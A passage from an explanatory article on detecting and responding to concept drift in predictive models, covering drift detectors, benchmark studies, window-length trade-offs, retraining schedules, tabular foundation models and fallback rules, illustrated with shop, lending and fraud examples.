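Both detectors monitor only the error rate, which is an unreliable guide to changes in p(y|x). In the first section's shop, the error rate stays at 25% when both types of customer buy less, so neither detector has a change to detect. It rises to 28% when only the mix of customers changes. That three-point rise equals three standard errors after 1,875 outcomes, so there will probably be an alarm eventually, even though the old model doesn't need replacing. DDM also detects only increases in the error rate, whereas ADWIN detects changes in either direction.

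The shop can avoid these mistakes by tracking each type separately. If type A's error rises from 20% to 40%, the increase equals three standard errors after 36 type A customers, whatever happens to type B or to the mix. But with dozens of inputs, there are too many kinds of customer to track one by one.

DetectShift, the method by Maia Polo and colleagues that divides a shift into a part for the inputs and a part for the relationship, includes a test of p(y|x) that works with many inputs. It needs labelled outcomes from both periods:

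1. Train one classifier to guess which period a case came from using its inputs and outcome, and another using its inputs alone. The extra information from the outcome measures the change in p(y|x).
2. Estimate a single p(y|x) from the labelled training cases of both periods.
3. Replace the outcomes in the new period's test cases with random draws from this estimate, and recalculate the measure. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
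4. Signal a change if the real measure is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

If both types of customer in the shop buy less but the mix of types stays the same, knowing a customer's type doesn't help you tell which period they came from, but knowing that they bought something makes the earlier period more likely. If only the mix changes, knowing whether they bought something doesn't help once you know their type.

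The test controls false alarms only approximately. If the estimate in step 2 is poor, the simulated outcomes will differ from real ones even when nothing has changed. Maia Polo and colleagues prove a limit on the extra false alarms, but this limit depends on the estimate's total error over the batch, so it can be too weak to be useful for large batches.

They applied the method to Brazilian credit records for 20,000 people a month from August 2019 to May 2020. From February 2020, more of the total shift came from changes in p(y) and p(y|x). They suspect that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment intervals, caused this. The outcome was whether someone fell 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months, so nobody could have obtained February's result before May.

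### Tests with known changes

In real data, usually nobody knows when the relationship changed, which makes it hard to tell a correct alarm from a false one. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) therefore shuffled each of seven real datasets to break up any existing changes, then introduced one new change at a random point. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, and chose each detector's settings using only the other six datasets.

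The change closest to pure concept shift relabelled every case of one class as another and left the inputs unchanged. An alarm counted as correct if it came before a deadline set 500 to 2,500 cases after the change was complete. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is roughly the share of changes detected, and F1 is high only if both are high. The table gives results for six of the 14 detectors.

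| Detector | F1, sudden change | Recall, sudden change | Precision, gradual change | Recall, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED, which compares parts of a window much as ADWIN does, had the best F1 but still missed about four in ten changes. When the change was gradual, about three quarters of its alarms were false. GMA raised alarms almost constantly and so detected every change. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, so its scores of zero are consistent with the impossibility result in the previous section. When the experimenters suddenly rearranged the inputs instead, ABCD(X) had an F1 of 0.98.

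These figures are more useful for ranking the detectors than for predicting how well one will work in a particular system. Each stream contained only one change, so there were many chances for a false alarm and few for a correct one. The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and it kept learning after the change, so part of the rise in errors would have faded without any alarm. The scores also depend on the model. On electricity-price data, ADWIN's F1 was 0.19 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.68 with a boosted ensemble, and DDM's was 0.06 and 0.40. In every trial, the true outcome arrived immediately after the prediction, which a lender can't expect.

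In 2026, Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones. They measured the model's AUC after it responded to any alarms, but did not report how many alarms were correct. When changes were sudden, six window-based detectors, including ADWIN, scored 0.60 or 0.61 with Hoeffding trees. An adaptive random forest, which replaces its trees when they start to fail, scored 0.94.

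The forest relies on a detector such as ADWIN for its own alarms, so this doesn't show that it detects changes better. Its advantage must come largely from using many trees and from how it replaces them. One of the six window-based detectors, D3, monitors only the inputs, yet it did as well as the five that monitor errors. This suggests that the score hardly measured detection.

### The window dilemma

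In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector has to compare samples from two stretches of time rather than two moments. Each stretch may mix several relationships between inputs and outcomes, so the result depends on where the stretches begin and end. Suppose type A customers buy with probability 0.8 on weekdays and 0.4 at weekends. A detector that compares Saturday with Friday finds a large change, but one that compares this week with last week finds none.

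In one example, the average of a quantity rises in steps from 0 to 10. If a detector cuts the record in half, the averages of the two halves differ by only 5, so comparing windows can badly misjudge the size of a change. But in this example a cut after any step gives a difference of 5, so the choice of window affects whether the detector finds a change much less than it affects the estimated size.

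They also object that nobody can check most alarms on real data. A model may become more accurate with a detector only because frequent alarms lead to frequent retraining on recent data. Gama and colleagues, for example, reported good results on Australian electricity prices without knowing whether or when the relationship had changed. In the tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues on data from the same market, a rule that repeated the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Hoeffding tree with ADWIN.

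One study compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. A plain random forest, retrained at regular intervals on all past data without a detector, had a median rank of 3. The adaptive random forest had a median rank of 2, and Hoeffding trees had median ranks of 9 with DDM, 12 with ADWIN and 13 with no detector. The adaptive forest had the advantage of learning after every case. When the researchers made it wait for updates as the plain forests did, the most accurate method on every stream was a plain forest, trained on either all past data or only recent data.

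The choice of model clearly mattered more than the detector, but most of these comparisons change the model as well, so they don't show that detectors are useless. With the same Hoeffding tree, adding DDM raised accuracy on seven streams, lowered it on two and made no difference on two. But with naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, resetting the model at regular intervals beat DDM on nine of the 11 streams.

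Choosing which time windows to compare defines the question, and this is the best reply to the criticism that detecting change is an ill-posed problem. The question "Did the model make more errors this month than last month, by more than chance allows?" has a definite answer, and a developer who fixes the months in advance can calculate the risk of a false alarm. With ADWIN, a developer need not fix the cut in advance, because its bound covers many possible cuts. A shop that orders stock weekly has a good reason to compare whole weeks and ignore differences between weekdays and weekends. Experiments like those by Cerqueira and colleagues also make it possible to check alarms against known changes, although only artificial ones in shuffled data.

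This reply answers the logical objection better than the practical one. An alarm shows that two periods differ, but not why they differ or whether a new model would do better. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detection methods that show where and how the data changed. Their results suggest that this information could help developers choose between training on all past data and training on recent data. The plain forest trained on all past data beat the one trained on recent data on eight streams and lost on three, and a developer has to choose between them before seeing the results.

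### Monitoring by proxy

Banks and other institutions that make risk decisions often monitor proxies while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov lists seven kinds:

- the distribution of the model's scores;
- the distribution of its inputs;
- its uncertainty;
- disagreement between models;
- operational signals, such as complaints and manual reviews;
- outcomes that arrive early;
- approximate labels from other sources, such as alerts from card networks.

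Solozobov tested the first three proxies on six months of card transactions, 590,540 in total, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and computed the proxies for five later 30-day periods. The combined proxy score changed noticeably in all five periods when Solozobov added noise to three inputs, and also when some of the labels changed along with the inputs. Solozobov then kept the inputs the same and relabelled more and more fraud as legitimate, until only 0.2% of transactions counted as fraud. In every period, the proxies had the same values as without the relabelling, so they did not detect it.

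The two perfect results are weaker than they look. The noise was strong enough to push the input measure to its limit in the first period. A detection also meant that the score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same transactions without the noise, and a real bank has no unaltered copy to compare with.

Solozobov did not test four of the proxies, including the two most likely to reveal concept shift, complaints and early fraud reports. Like a missed first loan payment, these reflect events after the prediction. Solozobov rates disagreement between models as moderately able to detect changes in p(y|x), but it can reveal pure concept shift only if at least one of the models learns from newer outcomes. If both models stay fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs.

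Solozobov also combines the proxies with the age and completeness of the known outcomes into a score for whether the evidence is good enough to support decisions. In a simulation without drift, the score fell below the minimum after about 32 days. That time depends heavily on Solozobov's assumption that evidence loses about 45% of its freshness in 30 days, so it doesn't measure how fast fraud changes.

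### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can count how many of its approved loans went bad but not how many good loans it turned down.

Suppose the lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%, so it refuses a group whose predicted chance is 70%. A new employer then opens nearby, and the group's true chance rises to 90%. The lender should now approve these people, but because it still refuses them, its approved loans perform as before. No detector that relies on the outcomes of approved loans can detect the change, however many loans the lender makes.

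Approved cases can also give a false alarm if loan officers use information the model lacks. Suppose half of the applicants with identical inputs have secure jobs and a 90% chance of repaying, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 50% chance. If officers approve only those with secure jobs, the lender sees a repayment rate of 90%. If they start to approve everyone, the rate falls to 70%, even though p(y|x) was always 70%.

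The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. If the lender refuses 500 people a week from the group in the first example and approves 2% of them instead, it makes ten extra loans a week. A rise in repayment from 70% to 90% would equal three standard errors after about 47 loans, which would take nearly five weeks plus the label delay. If nothing has changed, about 14 of the 47 borrowers will default, and those losses are the cost of checking. To estimate the model's error over all applicants, the lender has to count each of these loans 50 times, so a few unusual borrowers can distort the result.

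Other settings allow easier checks, or none. A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment can ask the customer whether it was fraudulent, without letting the payment through. But a hospital can't withhold intensive care from randomly chosen patients to find out whether its model still correctly predicts how they would fare without that care.

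## Updating a model after the relationship has changed

After a change, the outcomes already collected reflect the old relationship, and few new ones are available. Fitting the model to more of the old data reduces its random error but biases it toward the old relationship. The best amount of old data to include depends on how fast the relationship is changing and how noisy the outcomes are.

### How far back to look

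Suppose the shop from the first section estimates type A's probability of buying by averaging the last w type A outcomes, while the true probability drifts steadily by d per customer. Let s be the standard deviation of a single outcome. The average has a standard error of s/√w. Its data are about w/2 customers old on average, so it also lags behind the truth by about dw/2. The total error is roughly

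s/√w + dw/2

which is smallest at w = (s/d)<sup>2/3</sup>. For a yes-or-no outcome s is about 0.5. If d is 0.0005, or 5 percentage points per 100 customers, the best window is 1,000<sup>2/3</sup> = 100.

| Window | Random error | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer, but the error only halves. (Adding the two errors slightly overstates the total, because they sometimes cancel; minimising the expected squared error instead gives a window of 126.) Earlier theory, summarised in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023), gives the same cube-root law for whole classifiers, and no method can guarantee a better rate.

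The best window is different after a sudden break. Suppose the probability was stable until it jumped by J exactly n customers ago. Any window of up to n outcomes contains only new data, so the longest of these is the best. A longer window adds an error of J(1 − n/w) from the old outcomes. If the stable history is very long, this formula makes it best to use either the n new outcomes alone or everything. Using only the new outcomes is better once n exceeds (s/J)². That takes two customers when type A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but 100 when it falls by 5 points. In the second case, even a shop that knew the exact date of the break would do better to keep using its old data for the first 100 customers.

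The shop usually doesn't know when the change happened. With a fixed window of 100, its average falls below 0.5 about 75 type A customers after the true probability drops to 0.4, and until then the shop keeps predicting "buys". A window of 25 shortens the delay to about 19 customers but makes the predictions more sensitive to random variation. If the true probability stays at 0.4, an average of 25 outcomes is above 0.5 about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for an average of 100. Instacart accepted this risk in 2020 when it cut its training data to at most ten days.

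Tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues, who reset a Hoeffding tree every 60 cases, show how much the right length varies between tasks. Resetting raised accuracy from 27.3% to 53.9% on a stream in which the tree has to recognise ten buildings from the colours in webcam pictures. It lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0% on a stream of insect recordings with six classes and sudden changes, presumably because 60 cases are too few to learn six classes.

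### Letting the data choose the window

ADWIN shortens its window when it finds a change. Mazzetto and Upfal work in the opposite direction and lengthen the window until the data give a reason to stop:

1. Start with the latest outcome, so r = 1.
2. Compare the latest r outcomes with the latest 2r.
3. If the difference is small enough to be sampling noise, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest r.

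Doubling the window reduces the random error by a known amount, and the comparison in step 2 limits how much extra drift error it can add, so the method doesn't need to estimate the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the best possible window, even though the algorithm isn't given how fast the relationship is changing.

The constants in the proof are large, however. For the shop's average, the tolerance in step 3 is at least 2/√r. Even after type A's fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the two samples differ by at most 0.2, so the algorithm would keep including old data until more than 100 new outcomes had arrived. Someone who knew the date of the change could have dropped the old data after two, by the calculation above. Part of that difference is unavoidable when the date is unknown, and part comes from the large tolerance that the proof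 requires.

### Giving old data less weight

A developer can also keep the old outcomes but give them less weight. If each outcome gets 0.98 times the weight of the one after it, the weighted average has about the same random error and lag as a window of 100. After a sudden break, the weighted average adapts slightly faster, passing 0.5 after 69 customers instead of 75. But outcomes from before the break never lose all their weight, and after 100 customers they still have 13% of the total.

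When the date of the break is known, it makes more sense to give all the old data one weight and all the new data another. Suppose the old estimate is precise but off by J, and the new average is based on n outcomes. The squared error is lowest if the new average gets the weight

J² / (J² + s²/n)

With ten new outcomes, this is 0.86 for a jump of 0.4 and 0.09 for a jump of 0.05. But the developer doesn't know J and has to estimate it from the same ten outcomes. Forecasters of share returns had this problem in the 1990s, when they had only a few years of data on the new normal level of the dividend yield.

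### Keeping several models

An ensemble combines models from different periods, which avoids the need to choose a single window. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm of 2001 trains a new model on each block of data and, once the ensemble is full, drops the model that does worst on the latest block. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble of 2003 weights each model based on its accuracy on the latest block. The adaptive random forest from the previous section is another such ensemble.

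Reweighting is most useful when an old relationship returns. Suppose the shop has one model from ordinary months, when type A customers buy with probability 0.8, and one from last December, when they bought with probability 0.4. If four of the next ten type A customers buy, that result is about 46 times as probable under the December model as under the ordinary one, so ten outcomes are enough to switch models with some confidence. If the shop had deleted the December model, it would have to estimate the probability from scratch, and after ten customers its estimate would have a standard error of 0.15.

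The ensemble can only reuse a relationship it has stored, though. If type A's probability falls to 0.1, both old models are wrong, and the shop has to learn a new one at the usual speed. The weights also depend on recent accuracy, so the developer still has to decide how many recent outcomes to count.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Many companies replace the whole model from time to time, either on fixed dates or when they see a sign that the old one is failing. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes began to change halfway through. The change was sudden, gradual over 1,000 cases, or a repeated switch between two relationships every 1,000 cases. The system could retrain a linear model only 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use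 until the new one was ready. The table shows the average accuracy after the change began.

| When the system retrains | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent error exceeds 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signals a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Updating the model on a schedule worked clearly better than updating it after an alarm when changes were sudden or gradual. Updating after an alarm worked better for recurring changes, probably because the alarms tended to go off soon after each switch, but that difference could be due to chance.

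The error rule failed mainly because it reacted to noise. Before the change, the model was wrong about 23.8% of the time. The rule averaged the last 200 cases, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the 27% threshold was only about one standard error above the normal error rate. With the fastest retraining, the rule used up its entire allowance before the change.

Slower retraining helped the error rule, because the system couldn't start a new retraining until the previous one had finished. In the slowest of the main settings, the rule's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average. The experiment is therefore better evidence against oversensitive alarms than against alarms in general. A higher threshold or a minimum gap between retrainings would probably have removed most of the schedule's lead.

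ADWIN, by contrast, signalled gradual changes too rarely and used only 30% of the allowed retrainings on them. Slow retraining can also disrupt a schedule. When a new model took 520 cases to arrive and the schedule called for one every 500, the system skipped every other retraining.

Dasari also tried updating the model slightly after every outcome. This gave about 77% accuracy on the artificial streams, with or without full retraining, compared with 66% for scheduled retraining alone. The result depends on outcomes arriving immediately, but one of the study's two real datasets consists of loans, whose outcomes take time to arrive.

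Drift alarms look better when they can reduce the number of retrainings than when that number is fixed. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), malware classifiers did much better when retrained at every interval than when never retrained, and retraining only after an alarm worked about as well as retraining at every interval. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the alarm-driven system trains a subset of the models that the scheduled system trains, so its training can't take more computation.

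Cabrera Martin and colleagues also found that frequent retraining on a sliding window was often the most accurate, and that retraining after ADWIN alarms was competitive while needing fewer updates. Their own method divides the inputs into clusters and retrains only where errors have risen, which cut the retraining effort by up to 75%. But they created the shifts by altering ordinary datasets cluster by cluster, which favours a method that looks for change in clusters.

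On this evidence, a simple schedule usually matches a detector for accuracy, and the main reason to use a detector is cost. The saving depends on the cost of each retraining. Suppose avoidable errors cost the shop nothing on the day of a retraining, £1 the next day, £2 the day after, and so on, and each retraining costs £200. Retraining every T days then costs about 200/T + T/2 pounds a day in total, which is lowest at T = 20. If each retraining cost £2, the best interval would be two days, and a detector could hardly improve on that schedule.

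*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes a more general version of this calculation, in which each period adds either the cost of retraining or a "staleness cost" from using an older model. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists validation, governance and disruption to users, as well as computing, among the costs of retraining.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared scheduled retraining with a system that decided when to retrain, and found that the result depended on the cost of retraining. The system cost more per case under two of three types of drift. When retraining carried a real cost, those two differences were no longer detectable, and the system cost less than scheduled retraining under the third type of drift and on the control streams.

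Frequent retraining is also risky when the model's decisions influence the outcomes, as in the hospital example earlier, because each new model can undo the conditions that made the last one accurate.

### Updating without training

Tabular foundation models make many of these methods unnecessary. Such a model reads a set of labelled rows, called its context, along with the new case, so a developer can update it by replacing rows. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and Xing, 2025) reports that TabPFN, an early model of this kind, used with a sliding window as its context, beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees on all the paper's changing benchmarks.

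*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to nine streams and newer models. Google's TabFM, with only the most recent rows as its context, averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for an adaptive random forest. In one stream, which is close to pure concept shift, the rule that classifies loan applicants switches every 7,500 cases while the distribution of applicants stays the same. The foundation models recovered quickly after the first switch, but by the next switch the adaptive random forest still hadn't regained even the lowest accuracy level that the study tracked.

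Context length involves the same trade-off as the length of the shop's window. The table gives the accuracy of TabICL, another of the models, on the loan stream and a stream of weather records.

| Rows in the context | Loan applicants (sudden changes) | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.1% | 78.8% |
| 250 | 93.5% | 79.6% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 81.8% |

More rows kept helping on the weather data, but on the loan data 1,000 rows did slightly worse than 500. The losses from a poor choice were small in both cases.

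More elaborate ways of choosing the rows made even less difference. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, proposed keeping recent and uncertain cases and removing redundant ones, and their method ranked first among the selection rules they tried. In the broader tests by Verma and colleagues, keeping the newest rows did as well. Careful selection helped only on a stream of electricity-meter readings with delayed labels, where the newest labelled rows were no longer very new.

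These models require a lot of computation. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per case on graphics processors, compared with 6 for the adaptive forest on an ordinary processor, mainly because it processes the whole context again for each prediction. They also need fresh labels as much as any other model. When the experimenters updated the context only once every 1,000 cases, TabICL's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on the meter readings, but by only one point on the weather data.

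### Choosing which outcomes to collect

When labels are expensive, a developer can collect them where the relationship has changed most. Liu and colleagues tried this with the California income model that lost 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each place, using the shared distribution of inputs described earlier, and then trained a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed most. For XGBoost, the tree picked out college-educated professionals who worked roughly full-time.

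They then drew 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico, either at random from the whole population or only from this group, and added them to the Californian training data. Across five types of model, the cases from this group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones did.

If the relationship has changed for only 10% of people, 250 random labels include about 25 from that group, and an estimate of the group's probability of the outcome has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If all 250 labels come from the group, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

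The comparison leaves out the labelled cases from the target that are needed to find the group. Liu and colleagues had a sample of 4,000 people from Puerto Rico, and a developer with that many labels might simply train on all of them. A more realistic plan would be to spend part of the labelling budget on a random sample, use it to find where the old model fails, and spend the rest there. The random sample also protects against a search that picks the wrong group. Liu and colleagues warn that targeted collection can raise ethical and privacy concerns if it singles out a marginalised group.

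### Adapting with 32 labels

A developer with only a few dozen labels can't learn a new relationship from scratch but may be able to adjust an old one. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) on 7,650 shifts between US states, covering three of the census tasks from WhyShift. They wrote each person's record as text ("The [feature name] is [value]") and used a language model to turn it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from these numbers, using data from 20,000 people in the source state. They then trained it a little further on 32 people from the target state and used another 32 to choose the settings.

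The language model was trained on a lot of text about jobs, education and places, so its embeddings might supply some of the information that the census columns leave out. On their own, the embeddings improved predictions of income and of who had moved house, but not of public health insurance. The 32 extra labels helped most with insurance. For the 500 insurance shifts with the largest changes in p(y|x), adding the labels raised the average F1 score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 insurance shifts, the gain was only 1.2 points.

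XGBoost had the 32 labels for choosing settings but not the 32 for further training, so the comparison isn't quite equal. Zeng and colleagues also tested using all 64 labels to choose settings. Splitting them between the two uses was clearly better on two of the tasks and made little difference on the income task.

It may seem surprising that 32 cases can improve a network with so many inputs. The further training uses small steps and starts from the source model, so most of what the network learned from the 20,000 old cases remains. Zeng and colleagues explain the trade-off with a classical limit on the target error. If α is the weight on the target data and β is their share of all the data, the random part of the limit is proportional to

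√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))

and the part due to the difference between the two places is proportional to 1 − α. With 32 target cases and 20,000 source cases, giving all the weight to the target makes the random part about 25 times as large as weighting every case equally. A small adjustment is therefore often the best that 32 labels can support, and it is enough only if the old relationship, expressed in terms of the new inputs, is already nearly right.

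Later work has weakened the case for embeddings. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the study with four language models and six states. Many networks trained on embeddings gave everyone the same prediction, even though networks with the same settings worked normally on the original columns. With the language model that Zeng and colleagues had used, 34 of 96 settings failed this way in both California and Puerto Rico. Accuracy can hide such a failure, since predicting a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico is right 89% of the time. The problem doesn't overturn Zeng and colleagues' result, because they used the F1 score, which does reveal it, and selected their settings with labels from the target. But Mattioli and colleagues also found that the ranking of the language models varied between states, so a result from one state may not hold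 in another.

*LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) found that embeddings improve neural networks for tables, but that these networks still generally perform worse than other methods, such as decision trees. Tabular foundation models are now a strong alternative. Zeng and colleagues outperformed one of these, the original TabPFN, but they gave it only rows from the source state, so its context contained no labelled examples of the new relationship.

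### When a new column is worth more than new rows

Sometimes no number of new rows will help much. In the hidden-variable example from the second section, the best retrained model without u had an error rate of 38%, while a model with u had an error rate of 14% without using any new outcomes. A developer without data on u would also have to collect new rows each time the share of cases with u changed.

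English proficiency explained the shift that affected the income model in Puerto Rico but not the one in South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may be irrelevant to the next.

Collecting new labelled cases is better than adding a missing variable if the outcome now depends differently on its causes, as when patients become resistant to a drug. A developer can test for this by measuring the suspected variable in a few hundred labelled cases from before and after the change. Adding the variable will fix the problem if people with the same value of it and the same existing inputs still have the same outcomes. Otherwise, the model needs new outcome data whether or not the variable is added.

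The old records must also contain the variable. Liu and colleagues could go back to the census survey, which included a question about English, but a shop can't easily find out what its customers were worried about in 2019. If it starts recording a new variable today, it can learn the variable's effect only from new rows, so it needs new data as well as the new variable.

### What to do until the new model is ready

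A fallback rule sets out in advance what a system does when its model may be wrong and no replacement exists yet. The system might use a simpler forecast, such as a recent average, act only on predictions that meet a stricter threshold, or send some decisions to a person.

People usually choose which cases to check manually by the model's confidence, but this rule fails under concept shift, when it is needed. Suppose a wrong decision costs £10 and a manual check costs £3. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 30%. The shop's old model gives type A customers a 20% chance of an error, so no one checks them. After their probability of buying falls to 0.4, the real chance of an error is 60%, but the model's estimate is still 20%, so they remain unchecked.

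A safer rule uses recent outcomes. For example, the shop could look at type A customers in blocks of 20 and switch to manual checks if the model is wrong about nine or more in a block. A block triggers the switch about 1% of the time under the old relationship and 94% of the time after the fall to 0.4. If outcomes take months to arrive, even this rule is too slow, and somebody has to act on outside knowledge, such as news of a lockdown or a change in the law.

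Human override works only if people have the time and information to do better than the model. If staff can check 50 cases a day and the rule sends them 500, they should start with the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. They may also have information the model lacks, but their experience comes from the old relationship too. The system should record both the model's prediction and the person's decision, so that the company can later find out which was right more often. Where a decision affects the outcome, as with a loan, the company will see only the result of the decision it made.

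The new model also needs checking before it takes over, because a false alarm may have triggered its training. A company can run it in the background, without letting it make decisions, and compare the two models' predictions where they disagree. In the shop they disagree about type A, and the new model is right 60% of the time. After 100 such outcomes, its expected accuracy is two standard errors above 50%. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* applies a similar idea continuously. A second copy of the model keeps learning in the background, and the gap between it and the model in use shows how much an update would change. If the company keeps the old model after the switch, it can restore that model quickly when the new one fails or the old relationship returns.
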